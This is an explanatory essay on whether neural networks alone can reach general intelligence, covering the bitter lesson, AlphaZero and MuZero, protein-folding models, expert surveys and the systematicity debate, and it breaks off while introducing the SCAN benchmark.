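# Can neural networks alone reach general intelligence, without solutions built for particular domains?

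## What the question asks and the terms it uses

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples or rewards instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It consists of many simple units, and training sets the strength of the connections between them. ChatGPT, Claude and most other well-known AI systems of the 2020s are built on neural networks. Some researchers expect neural networks alone to reach general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across very different domains, including new ones. Others think networks will also need components built for particular domains, explicit rules and logic, or general solutions that nobody has found yet.

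The disagreement is nearly as old as the field. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network whose connections changed with experience. By 1971 most of the field had turned to hand-written rules instead, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer. In one 1970s project, researchers asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and coded the answers as hundreds of if-then rules, which left out whatever the doctors knew but could not put into words. Neural networks later returned with many layers, under the name deep learning. The older name for the neural network approach as a whole is connectionism.

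### How training works

A single unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the total, for example one that turns every negative total into zero. In symbols, the output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Training sets the weights and the constant. The output becomes an input to units in the next layer. A network stores whatever it learns in its weights and constants, and large models have hundreds of billions of them.

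Training begins with random weights. For each example, the program computes a loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. For every weight w, it then uses calculus to find ∂L/∂w, the rate at which L would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions the network answers well, though nobody has chosen the value of any particular weight.

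A language model is a neural network that learns by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is about 0.7 if p was one half and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. Because the text already contains the correct next token, developers can train on huge quantities of web pages and books without paying anyone to label them. They call this stage pretraining. Scaling means pretraining with larger networks, more text and more computation.

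In reinforcement learning, a reward takes the place of the known answer. The network tries something, the outcome gets a score, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result and gives the score, so the method only works on tasks that a program can check. The program might run code the network wrote against a set of tests, or compare the final answer to a calculation with the correct value.

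Developers use this kind of training to make reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. This means they can use more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) traces the idea from a 2022 prompting technique to OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. A reasoning model's weights ordinarily do not change while it reasons, however long it takes.

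### Rival definitions of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, and the choice of one settles part of the dispute in advance.

On one view, general intelligence depends on how many different tasks a system performs as well as people do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took this view in remarks that appear in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He called himself "70 to 80% there" and expected, within a couple of years, a system that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though unevenly. On this view, how the system gained its abilities doesn't matter, so a company could reach AGI by training it for one trade after another.

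The rival view defines general intelligence by the ability to learn. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, proposed judging a system by its "skill-acquisition efficiency" rather than its performance at particular tasks. The foundation now defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Driving shows how much this efficiency can differ. According to Transformer, a teenager in Florida has to log 50 supervised hours before getting a licence, while the system in Waymo's self-driving cars has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation. The comparison somewhat understates the teenager's experience, since it leaves out some sixteen years of seeing and moving before the first lesson. Measured efficiency also depends on what is counted. In its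 newest test, the ARC Prize Foundation counts the moves a system makes in an unfamiliar game but not the reasoning between moves, so a model is not penalized for computing for an hour before each move.

Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, had put a similar idea in other terms much earlier, in *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002). He defined general intelligence by the "domain-independent skills" that a system needs to learn about many particular fields. He required the learning to be autonomous, goal-directed and adaptive, and he held that a system is general if it can acquire skills, however few it has now. Voss said that he was assuming such domain-independent abilities exist, an assumption that anyone who thinks intelligence is a bundle of specialised abilities will reject.

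A system can do well by one definition and badly by another. In March 2026 the leading models were good enough to power commercial tools that write software, yet they scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions that people can solve completely. At the time, they looked close to general intelligence by breadth and nowhere near it by efficiency. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions. The reverse can also happen. Voss wanted his prototype to reach roughly the level of an animal and put off language and logic until later. If it had worked, it would have been general by his definition but of little interest by Brockman's.

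### Four places for a domain-specific solution

A domain-specific solution is knowledge or machinery made for one kind of task. The clearest example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 using search and hand-written chess knowledge, with essentially no neural network. Voss used it to show how aiming for generality can hurt performance on one task, arguing that Deep Blue would not have become champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and make medical diagnoses.

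Chess knowledge is harder to locate in a neural network. If a company announces that a neural network alone now plays like a grandmaster, the knowledge could still be in the architecture, meaning the layout of units and connections before training starts. A designer might give the network an eight-by-eight input grid, a separate layer for each type of piece and one output for every possible move. All its weights would come from training, but it could only play chess. In this case, "neural networks alone" would mean a layout that works equally well for chess, French and the shapes of proteins. No layout is perfectly neutral, though. Each has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data, so the argument is about how narrow that bias is allowed to be.

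A general-purpose architecture can be trained only on master chess games, or by playing against itself with a reward for checkmate. The architecture has nothing specific to chess in it, but the training does, because a person picked the games or wrote the program that applies the rules and detects a win. Voss objected to this long before language models existed, writing that when people select and format the data beforehand, the additional intelligence "resides in the human, not the software". The ARC Prize Foundation makes much the same complaint about reasoning models. It says they can automate a domain if pretraining has covered the relevant knowledge and the domain offers an exact check on answers, and that both cost money to arrange for each new domain. On a strict reading, "alone" would then require a network that finds its own data and sets its own exercises.

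The harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its memory and gives it tools. For chess, it might keep a diagram of the current position, reject illegal moves or search ahead through thousands of continuations. It might also let the model use a chess engine, and the network would then need to do little more than call it at the right time. Read literally, "alone" would rule out all of this, but people are allowed pencil and paper, and it seems odd to deny a model the same. A model that writes its own chess engine when asked to play is hard to classify, because the engine is specific to chess and full of explicit rules, but a general network produced it.

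That leaves the learned weights. A language model that has read many game records among its other texts may come to use some of its weights to track where the pieces stand or to spot a fork. Researchers call an ability that nobody designed or specifically trained for an emergent capability. If this counts as forbidden help, no competent player could pass, including humans, since they all have chess-specific knowledge. The demand only makes sense if it concerns where the knowledge came from. The weights can be specialised to any degree, provided that a general method produced them.

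### Three claims that people run together

Much of the public argument about AGI mixes up three claims. The scaling claim is that today's language models will reach AGI once developers make them larger and train them longer. The neural claim is the weaker one that some neural method will reach it, perhaps one nobody has invented yet. The no-help claim is that a neural method can reach it without domain-specific solutions from its designers. Someone might accept the scaling claim but reject the no-help claim, for instance if they expect language models to master every profession once people have built a course of automatically marked exercises for each.

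Rejecting the scaling claim does not require rejecting the neural claim, as Yann LeCun's position shows. In early 2025, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he denied that scaling up language models would lead to human-level AI, Fortune (2025) reported. His alternative is also a neural network, but it predicts compressed descriptions of what it observes instead of raw words or pixels. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that he would bet on another new architecture bringing as big a gain as the transformer (the 2017 network design behind today's language models) brought over its predecessor. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, treats this as a concession in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and takes it as a sign that insiders are losing faith. But the transformer and its predecessor are both neural networks,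 so Altman's bet does not affect the neural claim. Nor does it strictly contradict the scaling claim, since scaling could work even if a better route exists.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* defends the neural claim by arguing that the human brain is a neural network and has general intelligence, so AGI will very likely use neural networks too. I would not use this argument to support anything more, because brain cells differ from the units in a program and brains do not start blank. Babies a few minutes old already prefer to look at face-like patterns, so if anything, the brain is evidence against the no-help claim.

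The most quoted evidence about expert opinion comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. For its report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025) gathered 24 experienced researchers and also surveyed the wider community. It received 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students. Two thirds of the respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and just over half were in North America. In the result that made the news, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, as quoted in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Respondents chose which themes to answer (just over 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and embodiment), so the 76% may well be a share of fewer than 475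 people.

The figure bears directly on the scaling claim but not on the other two, and articles about the survey reported it in different terms. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced the survey's "current AI approaches" with "large language models". Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM, went further and reported that most of the researchers believe deep learning alone isn't enough, which contradicts the neural claim.

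Another question in the survey gives Brodsky's version some support. It asked for the smallest share of symbolic techniques (explicit rules and logic) that human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8% of respondents said half or more. But only the roughly 260 people who had picked the reasoning theme answered, and most of them called the topic relevant to their own research. It is also unclear what it would mean for a system to be 50% symbolic. The Decoder reports that the panel's list of gaps includes long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory for past episodes. A new neural method could in principle fill any of them.

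The phrase "current approaches" is also dated. The AAAI study ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. By October 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) listed four sources of progress that had all kept working: pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at the time of answering, and the software around agents. A researcher who answered with only pretraining in mind might answer differently now. No later survey seems to have repeated the question. O'Donovan and colleagues collected 4,260 responses about risks and benefits, but they did so in June and July 2024, before the AAAI results. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, reported in the press in November 2026, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier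 development. That is a view about pace, and someone could hold it because they expect scaling to work.

The closest thing to an update is a report by a 12-person panel at Stanford, also from November 2026. As Constantin (2026) describes in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds that it lacks fresh, high-quality data and requires too much computation. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, all of which are compatible with the claim that neural networks alone can reach general intelligence. Its opinion is not wholly independent of the AAAI panel's, because its chair, Michael Wooldridge, sat on both panels and Peter Norvig contributed to both reports.

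### The four positions

Four answers to the question have serious defenders. Some researchers think general learning methods are enough. They argue that in the long run, systems that rely on computation tend to outperform those with built-in human knowledge, a pattern the computer scientist Rich Sutton named the bitter lesson. Advocates of hybrid (neurosymbolic) systems think networks must be combined with symbolic machinery, such as explicit rules, logic or search. Others think networks may be the right basis but still lack solutions to core problems that arise in every domain, such as modelling the world, planning or learning continually. Still others doubt that there is any general faculty to build, because they see intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities, each needing its own solution.

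## The view that general learning methods are enough

### The bitter lesson

The case for general methods usually starts from the history of the field. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that methods that exploit computation beat methods that exploit human knowledge of a subject "by a large margin".

Sutton observes that researchers tend to build their knowledge of a task into their programs. This helps at first, but later the gains level off and the built-in knowledge starts to hinder progress. The breakthrough then comes from a rival approach that scales up learning or search (trying out many possibilities). He attributes this pattern to computation getting exponentially cheaper, while a typical research project is slightly too short for the difference to matter. If the price halved every two years, the same money would buy about 2.8 times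 as much computation at the end of a three-year project as at the start, and good domain knowledge might improve results more than that extra computation would. After twenty years, the same money would buy about a thousand times as much.

Sutton draws his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech recognition contest sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using statistical methods, which relied on less built-in knowledge and more computation. Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation could work together in principle. In practice, he says, researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and built-in knowledge makes a method more complicated and so harder to scale. He would build in only "meta-methods" for discovering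 things, not people's own ideas about space, objects or other agents.

Four successes are fairly weak evidence for a law. Sutton does not count the projects where more computation achieved nothing, and he gives no rule for how long to wait before concluding that a knowledge-based approach has plateaued. The lesson is also only comparative, so general methods might beat hand-built ones every time and still fall short of general intelligence. It isn't specific to neural networks either, since it covers search as much as learning, and Sutton doubts that language models are the right way to apply it.

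Whether a chess method counts as general depends on what it is compared with. Sutton treats Deep Blue as a victory for general methods, because deep search beat programs that relied on a richer understanding of the game. Twenty years after Deep Blue, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described engines of the same type as specialised and presented their defeat as a victory for a general method.

### Taking human knowledge out of games

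*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how traditional chess engines work. They score a position by adding up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a weight that people have chosen or tuned. They look ahead with alpha-beta search, which skips any line of play provably worse than one already found, and use dozens of chess-specific rules of thumb to decide which other lines to cut short or extend. They also rely on a prepared book of openings and a table of solved endgames.

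DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, replaced hand-written scoring with neural networks that learned first by imitating human experts and then by playing against themselves. In 2017, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and Simonyan) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone and won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee. It still exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't affect the rules, so each position could supply eight training examples. AlphaZero did without that trick, which fails in chess because pawns only move forward, and the same algorithm learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

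### How AlphaZero works

AlphaZero combines one neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a position s and outputs a list of probabilities p, one for each possible move, and a number v. The number v estimates the final result on a scale where 1 is a win for the player to move, 0 is a draw and −1 is a loss.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations. In training it ran 800 simulations per move. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down the tree, at every step taking the move a with the highest value of

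Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average of the estimates v from earlier simulations that went through this move. P(s,a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The Q term favours moves that have turned out well, and the rest of the formula favours moves that have a high probability but that the search has rarely tried.

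For example, let c be 1 and suppose the search has made 16 tries from a position. It has tried one move 15 times, with an average result of 0.3 and a probability of 0.5, so that move scores 0.3 + 0.5 × 4/16 = 0.425. It has tried a second move once, with a result of 0.1 and a probability of 0.2, so that move scores 0.1 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.5. The search therefore tries the second move next. If the result is again 0.1, that move's score drops to about 0.38 and the search returns to the first move.

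When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path that led there. After the last simulation, the search returns π, the share of tries each move received. In training, the program picks its move at random in proportion to these shares, while in a match it plays the move with the most tries.

Training starts from random weights. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, and at the end the rules give a result z of 1, 0 or −1. Each position from the game then becomes a training example, and gradient descent adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

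L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The squared term shrinks as the estimate v approaches the actual result. The middle term shrinks as the network gives more probability to the moves the search favoured. The last term discourages very large weights. Because the search looks ahead, the moves it selects are usually better than those the network would choose immediately. Training moves the network towards the search's moves, so the next search starts from a better network, and the cycle repeats.

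DeepMind trained AlphaZero at chess for nine hours on 44 million games it played against itself, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and 64 to train the network. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading traditional engine, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. In shogi, it won 90 of 100 games against the program Elmo and lost eight.

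Stockfish's developers continued to use hand-built chess knowledge after this defeat. In 2020 they added a small neural network to score positions but kept the alpha-beta search and many of the chess-specific rules, and Stockfish has remained at or near the top of computer chess since. Learned scoring did win, as Sutton would predict, but his claim that built-in knowledge ends up inhibiting progress fits this case less well.

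### What stayed specific

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that AlphaZero still received from people. It had the complete rules of each game, which its search needed to work out the position after a move and to recognise the end of a game. The network's inputs and outputs had the shape of the board, with one layer of squares for each type of piece. The designers also set a maximum length for chess and shogi games and scaled the amount of random exploration to the usual number of legal moves. The encoding seems to have mattered little, since a cruder list of moves gave almost the same strength after slightly slower training.

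More important for a claim about general intelligence, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The algorithm was general, at least across three board games, but each network was specialized for one game.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program whose search relies entirely on learned predictions instead of the game's rules. MuZero has three learned parts. One turns the program's observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Another takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The last produces move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The hidden state need not resemble a board, because training only requires it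 to predict rewards, results and the moves that the search will choose.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games and beat the previous best program in 42 of them. People still supplied the environments, which determined the legal moves in the current position and gave the rewards. The method did not cover games with hidden information, such as poker, and its learned model could not represent chance events.

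The tree search was still hand-written too, and it improved results. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero with a version that used neither search nor the training targets that search provides. This version learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score. But a fully trained MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation per move, which suggests that the network had learned much of what search contributed during training. AlphaZero and MuZero are therefore not literally neural networks alone. This fits Sutton's view, since search is one of his two general methods, but advocates of hybrid systems can also cite these programs as examples of their approach.

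### One goal for every ability

Before AlphaZero, Go researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero had only the goal of winning and became good at all three. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) extended this idea to intelligence in general. It hypothesised that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward for an agent acting in its environment.

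"Reward is enough" describes an agent that receives an observation at each moment t and chooses an action Aₜ = α(Hₜ), where Hₜ is the whole history of its observations and actions and α is whatever method it uses to choose. The environment responds with a new observation and a reward, and the agent tries to maximise its total reward. This description doesn't mention language, memory or perception. The paper argues that an agent would develop them because it needs them to earn reward in a complex world. For example, a squirrel that only minimises hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals who might steal them. Even a reward for collecting round pebbles could lead an agent to study tides, invent quarrying machines and found a company.

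This thesis is close to true by definition, because if success in an environment requires language, then anything that succeeds there has language. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis so vague that it was almost meaningless and said it lacked specific evidence. The published reply *Scalar reward is not enough* objects to reducing reward to a single number, though Silver and colleagues had argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of several aims.

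The paper's riskier claim is a conjecture that agents will in practice learn these abilities by trial and error, if the agents are powerful enough and their world is rich enough. AlphaZero supports this only in small, closed worlds with clear results. The paper doesn't guarantee how much experience learning would take, which it says depends on the environment, the algorithm and the learner's inductive biases. It also accepts that some knowledge must be innate, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn. Evolution could have maximised reward in that case, but engineers cannot wait as long as evolution did, so the conjecture is less encouraging for them.

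On this view, an agent could reach general intelligence by learning from reward, but not by imitation alone. For example, a large collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was a single transformer with 1.2 billion weights that learned 604 tasks, mainly by imitation. With the same weights, it could play Atari games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Nando de Freitas, one of its creators, wrote on Twitter that it was "all about scale now". The work he listed as remaining included better memory and new kinds of data, which many people would call research problems rather than scaling.

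Gato overcame AlphaZero's limitation of one network per game. However, most of Gato's training examples of games and robot control came from specialist agents that had each learned a single task, so the training data still depended on domain-specific work. The result showed that one network could hold many skills, but not that it could learn new ones for itself. Later systems did not improve through scale alone either, since the reasoning models of 2024 depended on a new kind of training.

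### Protein folding

Predicting the shape of a protein is a better test of the bitter lesson than games, which have exact rules and allow unlimited practice. It is a scientific problem with limited experimental data and much expert knowledge that could be built in. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the task is to predict the positions of its atoms from the order of the amino acids.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was a neural network with a lot of biological and geometric knowledge built into it. It used aligned sequences of related proteins from many species, because positions that tend to mutate together are probably close to each other in the folded protein. The network also kept a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. Its triangle updates revised each entry using the entries that linked the pair to a third amino acid, because the distances between three points limit one another.

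AlphaFold 3 (2024) relied less on alignments and dropped the part of AlphaFold 2 that built the structure out of a rigid frame for each amino acid. Instead, it predicted atomic positions directly with a diffusion model, the type of network that generates images by removing noise step by step. It kept the pair table and the triangle updates.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) removed those as well in *SimpleFold*. Their model, developed at Apple, is built from standard transformer blocks. Its overall design comes from image generators, with the amino acid sequence in place of the text prompt. It starts from random atomic positions and learns which direction to move each atom. Earlier models often had built-in mathematics to ensure that rotating a protein does not change its predicted shape. SimpleFold has to learn this from training examples presented at random angles.

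The scores below measure how closely the predicted structures match the known ones overall, averaged over two standard sets of test proteins. A score of 1 is perfect, and CASP14 is the harder set. ESMFold, a model from Meta, is a useful comparison because it also works without alignments but keeps the pair table.

| Model | Alignments | Pair table | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
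| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |

SimpleFold gets 97% of AlphaFold 2's score on the easier test set, CAMEO22, but only 85% on the harder one, CASP14. Most of the shortfall seems to come from the missing alignments, since ESMFold, which also works without them, has a similar shortfall. Leaving out the pair table and triangle updates lowered the score slightly on CAMEO22 and not visibly on CASP14, though the models also differ in training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of these parts. Size also helped, as Sutton would expect. The CASP14 score rose from 0.611 for the smallest version of SimpleFold to 0.720 for the largest.

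SimpleFold still relies on biological knowledge, however. It processes each sequence with a language model that others had already trained on proteins, and it starts from standard shapes for each amino acid that a rule-based chemistry program provides. Only about 160,000 of the structures in its training set came from experiments, and nearly all of the other 8.7 million or so were predictions by earlier models, including AlphaFold 2. A general architecture could learn from those predictions once specialised models had made them, but it is unknown whether it could have succeeded without them.

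### Where the human ingenuity went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks described this pattern in 2019 in *A Better Lesson*, a week after Sutton's essay appeared. He argued that learning systems had moved human ingenuity elsewhere in AI rather than removing it. Designers of the image-recognition networks of the time, for example, had used convolution to build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Sutton himself had mentioned convolution as one of the few assumptions still built into modern vision systems. Brooks considered it the essence of their success and argued that making a network learn it from scratch would multiply the cost of training many times.

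Brooks also thought people were putting knowledge into the data. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not make this mistake, because stop signs are red. If engineers fix it by assembling a huge set of labelled pictures, he wrote, they are building in knowledge about colour as much as if they had programmed it. He also objected to the amount of computation and energy required, noting that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts while a human brain uses about 20.

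The best reply is that a choice which works in many domains is not a domain-specific solution, however much ingenuity went into it. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner with no bias, so we should measure how much design work each additional domain needs. On architecture, the evidence since 2019 goes against Brooks, who wrote that most machine learning problems needed a person to design a particular network. Engineers now use transformers for text, images and proteins. SimpleFold also learned to handle rotation, a symmetry its designers could have built in, and it competed well on the easier test.

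His point about data has held up better. Gato needed demonstrations for each task, SimpleFold needed the output of an earlier specialised model, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs someone to provide exercises and an automatic check in every field. If people have to keep supplying such help for each new field, general architectures would support the claim that neural networks are enough, but not the claim that they need no domain-specific help.

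### Rising ceilings

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made a newer case for expecting general methods to keep working in a 2025 written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* He first argued that GPT-1 wrote at roughly the level of an elementary school pupil in 2018 and the best models were at graduate level by 2024, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would not be odd, since the models learn from text that humans wrote. Demski conceded this and turned to how training methods had changed.

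A model that only imitates text is limited to what people can produce in large amounts. Developers then added human feedback, in which people compare answers and training favours the kind they prefer. This raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, which is often better than what they could write. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answers, so human judgement no longer sets the limit. Demski counted two major changes of method in about four years, ChatGPT in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024, and saw no reason to expect such changes to stop.

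He described two higher ceilings that future methods might approach. The deductive closure of human knowledge is everything that follows logically from what people already know, including conclusions that nobody has drawn because the premises lie in different fields. The inductive closure adds whatever one can infer by generalising from known facts, then everything that follows from those inferences, and so on. As evidence that models can generalise like this, he cited an experiment in which a language model, given only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, could sometimes write its code.

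Two changes of method are weak evidence of a trend, and each new method raised the ceiling on performance for a narrower range of tasks. Imitation works for anything people write about, human feedback for anything they can judge, and verifiable rewards only where a program can mark the answer. Progress on other tasks depends on skills carrying over from the checkable ones. Demski expects some carry-over, and reasoning models do perform better on many tasks outside their training. A ceiling is also only an upper limit, and models may not reach it. Demski reported that the models he used explained textbook category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) without errors but made basic mistakes when asked for a slightly new application, and that their proofs of new theorems tended to assume the conclusion.

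Those observations are now dated. Language models have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply during 2026. Demski had predicted that developers would fix such weaknesses one at a time, because they can retry after every failure. So far, this approach has worked better than a sceptic would have expected.

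Progress may not continue at the same speed. Demski himself said that much of it was driven by exponentially growing investment in computing, which could not last beyond 2030 without something extreme happening. Sutton's argument assumed that computation would get cheaper. Buying more computation at a similar price has the same effect, but only until the money runs out.

Benson-Tilsen gave current research less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030, and attributed an estimate of roughly 60% to Demski. He thinks general intelligence needs several algorithmic ideas that nobody has had yet, and that models cannot learn them from human writing because that writing leaves out the relevant thinking. Mathematicians, for example, publish finished proofs without the false starts that led to them. This is a serious problem for imitation, but less of one for reinforcement learning, where the model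 makes its own attempts and training favours the ones that succeed. AlphaZero needed no record of how grandmasters think, but it did need checkmate as a clear signal of success, and much scientific work has no comparable signal until years after the idea.

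## The view that neural networks need symbolic machinery

Supporters of hybrid systems doubt that better rewards or more experience will be enough, because they think the weakness lies in how networks represent what they know. In this debate, a symbol is something a program can store, copy and combine with other symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' form. In algebra, x + y = y + x holds whatever numbers x and y stand for, including numbers nobody has ever added. An ordinary neural network has no such rule to look up, so it may not treat an unfamiliar case the same way.

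Some symbolic machinery is general-purpose. A rule about pawn structure helps only at chess, but logic, search and programming languages are useful in almost every domain. If general intelligence needed a general-purpose symbolic component, neural networks alone would not be enough, but nobody would have to build a separate solution for each domain.

### The argument from systematicity

The philosophical case goes back to 1988, when two critics of connectionism, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that the mind is not a neural network, at least at the level where psychology describes it. Their main premise is that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". (Their own example was John and the girl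 he loves.)

They contrasted this with learning a language from a phrase book. Each entry is a separate fact, so a tourist could learn how to say that dogs chase cats without knowing how to say that cats chase dogs. Grammar explains why this never happens to native speakers. If "dogs" and "cats" are both noun phrases, and "chase" takes a noun phrase on either side, then one rule produces both sentences, along with "dogs chase dogs" and "cats chase cats". The words must also mean the same thing in each sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts, like sentences, must consist of reusable parts.

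In the networks of the time, one unit might stand for the thought that dogs chase cats and another for the thought that cats chase dogs. The design allowed a network to have the first unit without the second. Using finer features doesn't remove the problem, because a unit for "dogs as chaser" has no more built-in connection to "dogs as chased" than to "has a handle". Training might happen to produce both abilities, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a theory that guaranteed systematicity. They also thought systematicity extended beyond language, and were willing to bet that an animal able to pick out a square above a triangle could learn to pick out a triangle above a square.

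*Systematicity redux* sets out their challenge as a dilemma. A network that can't explain systematicity is not an adequate theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a system of symbols is only an account of the symbolic theory's hardware, not an alternative to the theory.

The second half of the dilemma matters to psychologists choosing between theories. It matters much less for whether neural networks can reach general intelligence, because a network that had learned to implement a symbol system would still be a neural network. On that question, the argument depends on what training produces, which experiments can test.

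### Symbols as patterns of activity

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed connectionists avoid structured representations, when several had already built them. The most precise proposal came from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky in the same year. He gave each word a list of numbers f and each role in the sentence a list r. To bind a word to its role, the network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. It then adds up the results for the whole sentence:

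T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The tensor product f ⊗ r is a grid whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in f times the j-th number in r.

This example encodes only the two nouns in "dogs chase cats". Dogs is (1, 2), cats is (3, 1), the role of chaser is (1, 1) and the role of chased is (1, −1). Dogs as chaser gives a grid with the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). Cats as chased gives a grid with the rows (3, −3) and (1, −1). Their sum, which represents the sentence, has the rows (4, −2) and (3, 1). For "cats chase dogs", the same steps give the rows (4, 2) and (3, −1).

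Every number in these grids mixes information about both animals, but the network can still separate them. To find the chaser in the first grid, it multiplies each row by the chaser role (1, 1), adds the products and divides by 2. The top row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The result, (1, 2), is the list for dogs. The chased animal cancels out because the two roles are at right angles.

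A network that uses this scheme can represent both sentences if it can represent either. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied that the words are not present in the grid as they are in a written sentence, so they can't help cause what happens next. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's proposal among several attempts to meet the challenge and finds it generally unclear whether any of them does. A practical drawback is that each further level of nesting multiplies the size of the grid. More importantly, Smolensky chose the roles and the method of combination himself, so he proved that a network can carry symbolic structure but left open whether it would learn to.

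### Testing networks on new combinations

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the argument experimentally. They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turn left, then jump. "Jump around right" means turn right and jump, four times. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat an action, while "and" and "after" join two commands. SCAN uses only 13 words and six actions, and anyone who has worked out the rules can carry out every command.

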